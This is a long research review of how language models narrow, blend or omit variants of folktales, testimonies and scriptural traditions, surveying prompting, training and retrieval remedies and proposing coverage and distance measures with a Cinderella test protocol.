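The Digital Orientalist's *Loss by Omission* tested how ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot summarized the first book of the *Milindapañha*, a Buddhist text about a Greek king who debates a monk. All three left out an unnamed female follower, the only woman in the text who takes an active part in the story on her own. Copilot left her out again when the tester asked it to list what its summary had missed. It had also drawn on 13 sources that the tester had not supplied. The article acknowledges that any summary omits most of its source, so an omission is not in itself a fault of the model.

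The shared omission is striking, but the follower is a minor character, and people might have left her out too. The Digital Orientalist did not test this by asking people to summarise the same text.

In a fair comparison, historians and models would summarize the same transcripts, with the same instruction and word limit and no access to the videos. Before anyone wrote a summary, other historians would list the details and disagreements that matter, so that nobody could choose them to suit the results. Graders would then count how many of these items each summary kept, without knowing who had written it. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) similarly checks automatic measures of coverage against summaries whose key points are known in advance.

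Readers who haven't read Luisa D.'s testimony can't know that a summary leaves out the blood, so asking them which summary they prefer would not be enough. Counting unsupported statements can also mislead. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people more often add outside information deliberately, to give context, while models more often make things up. A count that treats both as errors puts human writers at a disadvantage.

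Several historians would have to summarise each testimony, because they may leave out different details. If each had an even chance of mentioning the mother's blood, ten working independently would all omit it about one time in a thousand. If a chatbot omitted it from ten out of ten summaries, its readers would almost never learn of it. The comparison should therefore measure both how much the average summary retains and which details every summary omits.

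The Fortunoff and Shoah Foundation archives hold suitable material. *The Shape of Testimony* (2026) analysed 1,668 of their transcripts, which researchers can request from the two institutions. IMLS, the US federal agency for museums and libraries, lists a 2026 project at the University of North Texas to build an oral history benchmark that will support work on summarisation. Mlynář and colleagues estimate that the large archives hold a few hundred cases of repeated interviews with the same person. These would be especially useful because graders could check whether a summary keeps the differences between one narrator's versions, such as Eva B.'s two interpretations of the scene with the policeman.

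## Attempts to bring missing versions back

When a chatbot leaves out a variant of a folktale, a researcher has to work out whether the model never learned the variant or learned it but didn't produce it. A better prompt may bring out a variant the model learned, but one it never learned has to come from new training or from an archive.

### Unlearned or unsaid

The simplest way to test whether a model has learned a missing version is to change the prompt. Suppose a model always ends *The Silver Comb* with the forgiving river. If a researcher rewords the request and the model gives the island's ending, in which the girl turns into the river, it had probably learned that ending. If no wording produces that ending, the model may never have learned it.

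Failing to bring a variant back is weaker evidence than succeeding, because nobody can try every prompt. If a variant appears in 1 percent of a model's answers, there is a 37 percent chance that none of 100 answers will include it, and it takes about 300 answers to cut that chance to 5 percent. The model may also have stored the variant but be unable to produce it without help, so a failed search is stronger evidence that the variant is missing if the model cannot continue the recorded text from its opening.

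A model that knows only two versions of a tale may invent three more when asked for five. Unusual details help distinguish recall from invention. A model could easily guess that a river spirit drowns somebody, but it is unlikely to guess that the suitor in one Norwegian variant of ATU 955 has a silver nose. A researcher can also ask for recorded versions of a tale that doesn't exist, such as *The Silver Comb*, to see how readily the model makes them up. Web search has to be off during these tests, or the model could look the variant up.

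IslamicMMLU allows a similar comparison for religious law. Besides the 800 questions that name no school, Abdelaal and colleagues wrote 820 that ask for a particular school's ruling. If a model chooses the Hanbali ruling on congregational prayer when the question names no school, but answers correctly when asked for the Shafi'i position, it probably knew both rulings and defaulted to one. The model chooses from four options, so it can't invent a ruling, but it could still guess correctly a quarter of the time.

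### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling, the prompting method that Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy for typicality bias, has three steps:

1. The user asks for several answers instead of one, typically five.
2. The model writes the answers and states a probability for each.
3. The user or a program draws one answer at random, weighted by the stated probabilities, or keeps them all.

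The theory behind the method starts from a fully collapsed model, which always gives its most likely reply to a prompt. Such a model always tells the same joke when asked for one, and always gives the same list when asked for five. Picking from that list at random produces each joke a fifth of the time. If the model also gives a probability for each joke, picking according to those probabilities can produce unequal shares, which can match those of the model before preference tuning. Zhang and colleagues proved that this match is possible if the list is complete and the stated probabilities are accurate, but they did not prove that it happens.

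The experiments used ten models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, though not every model was tested on every task. For the writing tasks, each method produced 30 answers to each of 100 prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored quality out of 100, and the diversity figures give semantic diversity as a percentage. For stories, people also rated how much the two answers in a pair differed, on a scale from 1 to 4.

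| Measure | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems: diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems: quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories: diversity | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories: quality | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Stories: difference rated by people | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes: diversity | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes: quality | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
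| Questions with many answers: coverage | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| Questions with many answers: correct | 100% | 96% | 96% |

Asking the model to reason before listing its answers raised story diversity further, to 38.2. Verbalized sampling also helped at each stage of later training. In a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, diversity under ordinary prompting fell from 22.5 percent in the base model to 5.3 percent after DPO. With verbalized sampling, the DPO-trained model scored about 15 percent.

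Zhang and colleagues describe this as recovering two-thirds of the base model's diversity. But a model that deliberately writes five dissimilar poems would also score well, so the figure is not evidence that the model recovers anything it learned in pretraining.

The last two rows of the table are better evidence of recovery, because the researchers could check the answers against a list. They used 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state", and collected 100 answers per question with each method. Coverage rose from 10 to 67 percent while 96 percent of answers remained correct, so the models could produce many correct answers they did not give when asked for one at a time.

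Most of that gain came from asking for a list, and the probabilities added only three percentage points. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for all possible answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 78 percent of the correct answers with verbalized sampling and 93 percent with the plain request. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 89 and 92 percent.

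A model can also repeat a whole list. When asked for one state at a time, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 times out of 100. With verbalized sampling, which asked for 20 states per request, it gave "California" only five times in 100 answers, but it named just 20 states in all. The five lists must have contained the same 20 states, unless some lists contained repeats. The model can certainly name the other 30, so even 100 answers can leave out much of what a model has learned. Across all 40 questions, asking for further batches in the same conversation raised the model's coverage from 61 to 80 percent.

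### A prompt for a named tale

The paper's basic wording is "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities", followed by the request. With a folktale, this invites five new stories. A version for ATU 955 could read:

> Tell five recorded Norwegian versions of the folktale type ATU 955. For each, name the collector, the place and the year, and estimate its share of all recorded Norwegian versions. If you know fewer than five, give only those.

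The last sentence matters because a tale may have few variants. Every question in the coverage test had at least 20 correct answers, so a list of 20 could be entirely correct. If a tale has five recorded versions and the user asks for 20, a model that lists 20 must repeat some or invent at least 15.

Zhang and colleagues also tested factual accuracy, but their test would not reveal such inventions. They used questions with one correct answer and checked whether the top answer, or any of the five, was right, so four wrong answers beside a correct one did not lower the score.

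The shares a model states for each variant also need checking. Each of the nine Norwegian variants is a single recording, so each should get 11 percent. A model that gave Huss's variant 60 percent would probably be estimating how well known it is in print.

Zhang and colleagues compared stated probabilities with real frequencies for only one question, "Name a US state". They counted how often each state appeared in about 900 million web documents. GPT-4.1's stated probabilities were closer to those frequencies (a KL divergence of 0.14) than a list that weighted all states equally (0.44). This is promising, but training data contains far more about US states than about Norwegian folktales, and Zhang and colleagues call the experiment a toy task. The target was also the frequencies in web text, so if 95 percent of the online tellings of *The Silver Comb* have the forgiving river, a model that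 matched them perfectly would still give that version a probability of 95 percent.

In a test of simulated conversations about donating to charity, choosing replies at random matched real donations at least as well as choosing them by their stated probabilities, and both methods did better than ordinary prompting. The distance between simulated and real donations, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.39 with ordinary prompting, 0.25 with choice by stated probability and 0.20 with random choice. The two methods also differed in who set the number of candidate replies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using the probabilities.

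Users can also ask a model to state the probability of each answer and give only those below a threshold, such as 1 percent. This made Gemini 2.5 Flash's poems, stories and jokes more varied. It would be risky for a folktale, because a version the model has just made up also has a low probability.

A researcher therefore has to compare each recovered version with the recorded ones. *Large language models for folktale type automation based on motifs* suggests a way to do this at scale. A language model identified motifs in 13 variants of *Cinderella*, and the researchers compared its results with human judgements. They then applied the method to 77 variants from around the world and 33 in Slovene. The same procedure could flag a generated tale whose combination of motifs matches no known variant. But most of the Slovene tales had not yet been classified under *Cinderella*'s type number, so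 a version missing from an index is not necessarily an invention.

Having a model reason in different languages may also help. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that doing so widened the model's coverage of cultural knowledge and values. In Rathore's experiment, by contrast, the prompts were in regional languages.

### Training for variety

Developers can also change preference tuning itself. The usual KL penalty does two jobs at once. It equals the cross-entropy between the new model and the reference model, which is low when the new model writes text that the reference model finds likely, minus the new model's entropy, which is high when its answers vary. A single weight, β, controls both. Slocum and colleagues separated them in a method called Soft Preference Learning, which maximises

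average reward + γ × entropy − β × cross-entropy

If γ equals β, this is ordinary preference tuning. Raising γ rewards variety without forcing the model closer to the reference model. The best solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/γ) × exp(r(y)/γ)

If a model produces two versions equally often and 60 percent of raters prefer one of them, ordinary tuning at β = 0.1 raises that version's share to 98 percent. Raising γ to 0.2 lowers the share to 88 percent. At γ = 1 it is 60 percent, which matches the raters' preferences but may differ from the version's share in the tradition.

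The method also flattens the reference distribution. If three equally liked variants start at 70, 20 and 10 percent, setting γ to twice β changes their shares to 52, 28 and 20 percent. This setting takes the square root of each whole text's reference probability and then rescales, so wording matters here too. If a schoolbook version has one fixed text and an equally common oral version has ten wordings, the oral version would rise from 50 to 76 percent.

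Slocum and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with Soft Preference Learning and with DPO, then collected 16 answers to each of 500 requests. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. In all nine pairings, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature, and in six it also beat every other sampling method they tried. Quality still fell at high settings, but the answers never became mostly nonsense, which did happen when the researchers raised the temperature too far.

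Variety also helped with difficult school mathematics questions. Given 128 attempts, models trained with Soft Preference Learning solved 10 percent more of them than models trained with DPO. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium questions. Models trained with more weight on entropy were also less overconfident on multiple-choice tests.

These experiments included no traditional tales, and the method cannot distinguish a real disagreement from a mistake. Raters disagreed on 37 percent of comparisons in one dataset, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this may be random error. A high γ would preserve the errors along with the real disagreements.

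Newer methods try to make variety available on request. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with "mode tokens" that steer it toward different kinds of answer. *PRISM* (2026) lets users control which of several correct answers a model samples, and reports that this preserved variety during training on mathematics and code. For folktales, the modes would have to correspond to real communities or storytellers, and training a model only to make its answers different would not push it to learn that correspondence.

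### Fine-tuning on recorded variety

Supervised fine-tuning can restore variety if the examples contain it. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety with the collision ratio, the chance that two of a model's answers match divided by the chance that two human answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers match more often than people's do.

Models do not always start out too repetitive. For programming problems, the researchers measured how similar two programs' structures were instead of checking for exact matches. Before fine-tuning, the median ratios of four models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four ratios closer to 1.

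Their mathematics explains why errors can go either way. Across repeated training runs, the average gap between the model's collision probability and the target's is the sum of three terms:

variance + squared bias + 2 × (target · bias)

Bias here is the average error in the model's probabilities, and variance is how much those probabilities differ between runs. Variance and squared bias can only make a model more repetitive. The last term depends on where the errors fall. If the model gives too little probability to common answers and too much to rare ones, this term is negative and can outweigh the others.

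Fine-tuning on a small dataset can reduce the variety of a model's answers. One Qwen model started close to the human level on the three social surveys, but early fine-tuning raised its collision ratio to 2.22 on the US General Social Survey, meaning its effective number of answers was less than half that of people. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10 percent of the human level on every survey.

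A model might learn how much folktales vary from a few variants of many tales. Few tales have anything like 3,000 recorded variants, and the Norwegian ATU 955 has nine, but the survey models did not need thousands of answers to each question. Spread evenly over the 376 questions from the General Social Survey, 3,000 examples would be about eight per question. However, the survey prompts listed the possible answers, whereas a model asked for a folktale has to produce the variants itself.

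A collision ratio of 1 also doesn't mean that a model gives the right answers. A model could reproduce the five percentages for *The Silver Comb* but assign them to the wrong versions, with 50 percent for the drowned brother and 20 percent for the forgiving river. The chance of two answers matching would still be 32.5 percent.

### Retrieval from an archive

Retrieval-augmented generation avoids relying on the model's memory. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes the common form, in which software divides a collection into passages, converts them into vectors and stores them. When someone asks a question, the software finds the closest passages and gives them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. Readers can check the answer against the passages.

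Islamic assistants already answer from a collection of texts, partly because exact wording and attribution matter in scripture. According to *Ansari* (2026), such a system may not assert anything beyond its collection. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) searches more than 50,000 documents, cites each source it uses and inserts Qur'an verses word for word. Its instructions also require the model to acknowledge uncertainty when sources conflict.

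No published study appears to have tested retrieval from an archive of folktale variants. Even for Islamic law, Elmahjub and colleagues wrote in 2026 that systematic tests of retrieval were urgently needed. Related work suggests two ways a version could disappear even with retrieval.

The search may not find the missing version. *Fanar-Sadiq* retrieves 12 documents by default. If a system drew 12 of the 100 recordings of *The Silver Comb* at random, it would miss all five recordings with the island's ending 52 percent of the time. A real search ranks passages by similarity to the question, which could make the odds better or worse. Retrieving at least one recording from each community would solve this, provided that the archive records where each came from.

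The system may also find the version and then discard it, because many systems treat disagreement between documents as a problem to solve. A prompt in *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) tells the model to identify the "best-supported single candidate answer", although the model may also state remaining uncertainty. *ConflictRAG* (2026) sorts conflicts into differences of fact, time and opinion and handles each type differently. A folktale's variants fit none of these types, and a system that classed them as a factual conflict might try to pick one ending as correct.

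By contrast, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) argues that a system should present every valid answer to an ambiguous question and filter out only misinformation. It warns that methods designed to choose one answer may fail to do this. In a folktale archive, a version would count as valid if a source attests it, even if most sources disagree with it.

### What each remedy could fix

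Nobody has compared these methods on traditional material. The table infers from how each one works what it could do about the four outcomes.

| Remedy | Choosing the dominant version | Blending | Omission | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for several versions | Helps if the model learned others | May produce new blends | Helps, since one reply gives several | Little effect |
| Soft Preference Learning | Helps across many replies | No direct effect | Little effect, since each reply may still give one version | Uncertain |
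| Fine-tuning on variants | Helps with enough balanced examples | May help if examples keep variants separate | Helps only if examples mention other versions | May help if examples keep the storytellers' wording |
| Retrieval | Helps if the search finds rare versions | Helps if the answer keeps sources separate | Helps if the answer includes all versions found | Helps if the answer quotes the recording |

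The methods also differ in who can use them. Anyone can ask for several versions, though this makes replies longer. Both training methods require access to the model's weights or a company's fine-tuning service, and retrieval requires a digitised and labelled archive.

Prompting is least likely to fix smoothing. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the finished model flattened the style of stories even when instructed to preserve it. Asking for five versions in one reply may also leave less room for each storyteller's voice. A system that retrieves a recording of the upper-valley version and quotes it would keep the mother's curse at the water's edge, but if the system paraphrases the recording, it could still replace the curse with a peaceful ending.

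## How faithfulness to variation could be measured

To compare these remedies, a researcher needs a reference distribution, which is a weighted set of variants to measure a model's answers against. Changing the weights can make the same answers fail instead of pass.

### Choosing the reference distribution

For *The Silver Comb*, the weights could come from the 100 recordings, or from web pages that include those recordings and 900 copies of the schoolbook version. Suppose 20 people still tell the tale from memory: two in the mill villages, eight in the upper valley, four on the fishing coast, six on the island and none on the estate farms.

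Two models each generate the tale 100 times. Model A produces the forgiving river 92 times, the drowned brother 4 times, the departing fish twice, and the landlord and the island's ending once each. Model B produces each version 20 times. The last two columns give each model's distance from the reference, where 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.

| Weight by | River forgives | Brother drowns | Fish leave | Landlord whips her | Girl becomes river | Model A | Model B |
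|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 95% | 2% | 1.5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Recordings | 50% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Living tellers | 10% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 30% | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Communities equally | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.72 | 0 |

If the pass mark is a distance of 0.10, model A passes only when the weights are based on web pages, and model B passes only when all communities are weighted equally.

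Web pages are the right reference for testing whether a model has narrowed its training text. Living tellers show what a visitor would hear today, and recordings reflect what collectors chose to write down. Equal weights count a small community's version as much as a large one's, but each version's share then depends on where folklorists draw the line between versions. Wu and Bodhwani note that splitting one perspective in two can increase its influence without any change in what people think. If a folklorist divided the upper-valley version into two, its share under equal weights would rise from a fifth to a third.

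Scriptures raise the same problem. Most surviving Greek manuscripts of the New Testament contain the Byzantine text, but most modern critics prefer the Alexandrian text, so counting manuscripts would favour the text that critics trust less. Muslim scholars accept ten readings of the Qur'an, but most Muslims today use the Hafs transmission of one of them. If readings were weighted by the number of people who recite them today, almost any mention of the others would count as overrepresentation. The test of the four Sunni schools of law weighted them equally, treating 25 percent for each school as no preference.

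No weighting can include a variant that nobody recorded. *Forgotten books*, a study in *Science*, estimated how many medieval European narratives have disappeared. According to the University of Antwerp's *How much medieval literature did we lose?*, the researchers treated each work as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting. A common formula in ecology estimates the number of unseen species as at least f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of species seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. If collectors had recorded four endings of a tale once each and two endings twice each, the formula would suggest they missed at least four more. The formula assumes roughly random sightings, but collectors often sought out particular tellers or left out tales they found improper.

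No weighting suits every purpose, so researchers should choose one before testing, explain the choice, and also report the results under at least one other weighting.

### Distance and coverage

The distance in the table is total variation. Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Facts*, describe it as the smallest amount of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a reference P and a model Q, the formula adds up the differences over all variants v and halves the total:

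TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

Suppose a tale has three variants with reference shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and a model gives them 90, 10 and 0 percent of the time. The differences are 40, 20 and 20 percentage points, and the total variation is half their sum, or 0.40.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

In the example, M is 70, 20 and 10 percent. With logarithms to base 2, the two KL terms are 0.133 and 0.226 bits, and their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is about 0.18 bits on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary KL divergence from the reference to the model would be infinite, because the model never gives the third variant. Some researchers instead report the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.42 here. A reported figure is therefore hard to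 interpret unless they say which measure they used.

Coverage is the share of reference variants that appear at least once. The model gives two of the three variants, so its coverage is two thirds. ElephantBench's score K is a version of this measure for questions with two accounts, and it excludes failed answers.

A distance can be small even when the model omits a variant. If two variants have reference shares of 98 and 2 percent and the model always gives the first, the total variation is only 0.02 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence 0.01 bits, but coverage is one half. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking for missing answers separately. Coverage, however, doesn't measure how often the model gives each variant. A model that gave the three variants 98, 1 and 1 percent of the time would have full coverage, despite a total variation of 0.48 from their reference shares.

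Chance affects both measures. A rare variant can be missing from 100 answers by chance. If a model matched the recorded shares of *The Silver Comb* perfectly, 100 answers would still differ from them by about 0.07 on average. The recordings are also a sample, and two sets of 100 from the same tradition would typically differ by about 0.10, so a researcher can't expect a model to match them more closely than that.

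### Sorting texts without a list of variants

These formulas require tellings that are already sorted into variants, and the sorting is the difficult part with free text. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) automated the sorting for Goodreads reviews of 100 books. For each book, they took 1,000 human reviews and grouped sentences with similar meanings into "aspects", such as remarks about how long the author takes to write a book. They then counted the sentences on each aspect in every review and grouped the reviews into five "perspectives". A perspective is therefore a typical combination of aspects, much as a variant is a combination of motifs.

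Five models wrote 100 reviews of each book with a plain request, with the same request at a higher temperature, and with persona prompting, which asks the model to write each review as a different fictional person. The table gives coverage in percent for the three methods, in that order.

| Model | Aspects covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 72, 77, 98 | 29, 29, 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64, 76, 92 | 32, 36, 38 |
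| GPT-4.1 mini | 41, 52, 66 | 36, 41, 50 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59, 74, 69 | 38, 45, 44 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 73, 84, 76 | 43, 52, 40 |

When given personas, Gemini mentioned 98 percent of the aspects that readers mention but produced only 34 percent of the perspectives. Human reviews that the researchers had set aside covered 98 percent of the perspectives. A model could similarly use every recorded motif somewhere in 100 tellings of a folktale without telling most of the variants, and a coverage score for motifs would not reveal the omission.

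Majer and colleagues write that in every model, persona prompting increased aspect coverage more than a higher temperature did. Their figures show this for Gemini, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, but the two OLMo models covered more aspects with the higher temperature.

The result for perspectives is also less certain than the one for aspects. The researchers define a perspective by the proportions of its aspects, but they grouped the reviews by counts, so a review's length may have influenced its group. If a model's reviews are all about the same length, they could fall into one or two groups partly for that reason. The Jensen–Shannon figures for aspects and perspectives also can't be compared directly, because the one for perspectives is squared. For Gemini with personas, the figure is 0.12 for aspects and 0.075 for perspectives, but the square root of 0.075 is about 0.27, which is higher than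 the figure for aspects.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured coverage without sorting texts into groups. They converted texts to vectors and counted a human text as covered if at least one of the model's texts lay within a fixed distance of it. To show how high a score one can reasonably expect, they also measured how well a second human sample of the same size covered the first. On Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words, the second human sample covered 89 percent of the first, while five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters averaged 47 percent.

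The models nevertheless wrote stories that resembled human ones. On average, 97 percent of their stories lay close to some human story, compared with 90 percent for the second human sample. A test of whether each story looked authentic would have ranked the models above the fans. The models fell furthest behind the fans on stories unlike most others. The passages that one model missed were more likely to include characters from outside the Harry Potter books and to use sentence fragments. But the fans had not been given the models' prompt, so part of the gap may come from the difference in task.

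Yang and colleagues also had two people and two language models judge pairs of neighbouring texts. The judges found clearly similar events in only 32 percent of pairs of a covered fan story and its nearest generated story, compared with 11 percent for uncovered fan stories and 42 percent for pairs of human-written stories. Closeness between vectors is therefore weak evidence that two texts tell the same events, which are much of what distinguishes variants.

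Another problem with comparing a model's output with a tradition's average vector, as Rathore did, is that averaging removes the differences a test of variants should measure. If a tradition has two variants whose vectors have a similarity of 0.2, each has a similarity of 0.77 to their average. A blend whose vector lay halfway between them would score 1, so the measure would rank a version that nobody told above both recorded ones.

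### Detecting motifs in *Cinderella*

Coding motifs avoids this problem because it records what happens in each tale. In *Large language models for folktale type automation based on motifs*, Arčon, Robnik-Šikonja and Tratnik gave GPT-4.5 Preview whole *Cinderella* tales and a list of motifs. The model answered yes or no for each motif and added a comment if the tale had a modified form of it. In a test with 15 motifs and 13 variants in English, 98 percent of its answers matched the human annotations.

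That is about four errors in 195 answers, which is impressive but comes from a small test. Accuracy can also overstate a model's ability when most motifs are absent. If a motif occurs in a tenth of the tales, a program that always answers no will be 90 percent accurate and never find it. The researchers did not report a separate accuracy figure for the Slovene tales they coded later.

In *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* (Alyami and Finlayson, 2026), four annotators judged whether single sentences expressed any of 200 motifs. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.85 for motifs stated plainly, such as "seven daughters", but 0.53 for motifs expressed indirectly, as when men show resourcefulness by secretly building a raft. Two small language models given no examples had F1 scores of 0.61 and 0.74, and fine-tuning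 raised the higher score to 0.85.

The models in this test saw one sentence at a time, while GPT-4.5 read whole tales, so the lower scores do not contradict the 98 percent. They suggest that a model can probably find a stated detail, such as a lost slipper, but that folklorists should check anything a storyteller only implies, such as the menace of a suitor with a splendid house.

The list of motifs can be biased too. Arčon and colleagues point out that the ATU index describes *Cinderella* largely as the Grimms told it. Among 77 variants from around the world, a cruel stepmother appeared in 75 percent, a stepdaughter heroine in 70 percent and a slipper test in 66 percent. Most of the other motifs appeared in fewer than a third of the tales, and glass shoes in only a few. When software grouped the tales by these motifs, 19 tales formed a cluster in which no motif was very common. Those tales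 may share little besides being poorly described by the list.

The model's comments helped the researchers correct this. For example, comments on tales without helpful birds mentioned a cow or a bull that helped instead, so the researchers added helpful domestic animals to the list. The wording of motifs also mattered because the model interpreted them literally. Changing "clothes produced by magic" to "magic clothes" changed which tales were counted as having the motif.

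Published indexes are also incomplete. Alyami and Finlayson found vipers in at least 175 places in the *Arabian Nights*, while the index they used lists 12. A researcher therefore has to search the tales themselves before calling a combination of motifs unattested.

### A proposed test for one tale type

Nobody has yet carried out the protocol proposed below. It uses *Cinderella* (ATU 510A) because folklorists have recorded so many variants of it. In 1893, Marian Roalfe Cox published 345 variants of *Cinderella* and two related tales.

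1. Folklorists who know the traditions collect recorded variants with their places, tellers and dates, and sort them into versions. They draw up the list of motifs from the whole collection and publish the weights.
2. The researcher randomly sets aside half of the variants as a human baseline and uses the other half as the reference.
3. The researcher asks each model to "tell me the story of Cinderella" in 300 separate conversations, at its default settings and without web search.
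4. A language model codes the motifs in all the tales. Two folklorists independently code 50 generated and 50 recorded ones, working from plain summaries so that the style does not reveal which are which.
5. The researcher keeps the automatic codes only for motifs on which the language model agrees with the folklorists about as well as they agree with each other. The folklorists code the rest by hand.

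Coders should classify tales one at a time and leave the counting to software. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 sets of 50 YouTube comments, it correctly named the most common category 84 percent of the time and the second most common 73 percent of the time. For the answer key, they had three models label each comment and used the majority label, which matched human judgement 95 percent of the time. They discarded comments without a majority label. A folktale study should keep such cases, because a tale that coders cannot place may be a blend.

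The researcher calculates coverage and distance directly from the codes, for both the generated tales and the held-out recordings, using samples of equal size. If the recordings cover 80 percent of the versions in the reference and the generated tales cover 40 percent, the model has covered half as many versions as the tradition's own storytellers.

Unattested combinations need a baseline even more. Fifteen motifs allow 32,768 combinations, so a genuine recording may easily have a unique one. The researcher can count how many motifs separate each tale from the closest reference variant, instead of counting new combinations. If held-out recordings differ from their closest match by two motifs on average and generated tales by five, blending or invention is likely. A folklorist should then read the most distant tales, and some of the others, because a motif code would miss details such as the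 ring of flesh that Refsum found in one of Gemini's tales.

Testing attribution requires a second prompt, which asks for a recorded version with its place and teller. The researcher then checks whether the source exists and whether it contains the story the model told. A model that names a real village but tells another village's story should pass the first check and fail the second.

With a third prompt, the researcher asks for a named variant. *Cinderella* suits this well because its best-known versions differ in ways that are easy to check. In Perrault's version, a godmother provides what the heroine needs for the ball, and the sisters cannot fit their feet into the slipper. In the Grimms' version, birds help her, a tree grows on her mother's grave and the sisters cut pieces off their feet. It would be an error for a model to include a fairy godmother in the Grimms' version. The researcher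 should also ask for rare recordings, since most models will have been trained on these two versions.

Wu and Bodhwani measure steering by how much closer a model moves to the requested target, not by how much its answers change. Suppose 2 percent of a model's default tellings match the Grimms' version, and 70 percent do when the user asks for it. The total variation distance from the target falls from 0.98 to 0.30, a gain of 0.68. If the model had switched to Basile's version instead, its answers would have changed just as visibly, but the gain would be zero or negative.

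The researcher could also ask 300 people to tell *Cinderella* from memory. Many English speakers would probably tell Perrault's version or the plot of a film based on it. A model that did the same would have low coverage of the recorded tradition, but its range of versions might be no narrower than that of the people its users would otherwise have asked.

### Matching each score to an aim

The scores serve different kinds of pluralism, and a good result on one can hide a failure on another.

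| Score | What it tests | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Distance over many answers | Distributional pluralism | A rare version that never appears |
| Coverage over many answers | Whether the model ever gives each version by default | Versions that appear once in 300 answers |
| Coverage within one answer | Overton pluralism | Versions that the model mentions but cannot tell |
| Gain on a named variant | Steerable pluralism | Variants that users do not know to ask for |
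| Attribution | Whether the source is real and told this story | Real sources that all come from one region |
| Difference from the closest recording | Whether the variety is genuine | A single version that the model copies every time |

A researcher can score coverage within one answer, and so measure omission, by asking a model to tell *Cinderella* without specifying a version and counting the versions each telling mentions. Asking the model separately which versions exist shows whether it can list the ones it left out.

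When a request has only one right answer, varying the answer is an error. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort requests into eight categories by which differences between answers are useful. A question with one verifiable answer should get the same answer each time. Answers to an encyclopedia question should offer different factual perspectives, and answers to a creative request should differ in elements such as plot or setting. The researchers warn that a model could misrepresent historical events if developers pushed it to vary its answers regardless of the task.

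They also tested whether naming the relevant kind of difference helps a language model judge variety. Over 105 pairs of answers, the verdicts of three models given such instructions correlated with human verdicts at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for an embedding-based measure. But such instructions do not remove the need for folklorists, and for creative writing only one of the three models did better than the embeddings, in a comparison of about 15 pairs.

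A request about a folktale can belong to any of these categories. "What do the sisters do to their feet in the Grimms' *Cinderella*?" has one answer, and a model that offered Perrault's version as an alternative would be wrong. An answer to "Where does *Cinderella* come from?" should cover several traditions. A parent who wants a bedtime story needs one good telling and at most a sentence saying that others exist.

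One version is also right when the tradition itself has only one, as may be true of *Counting Out Pay*.
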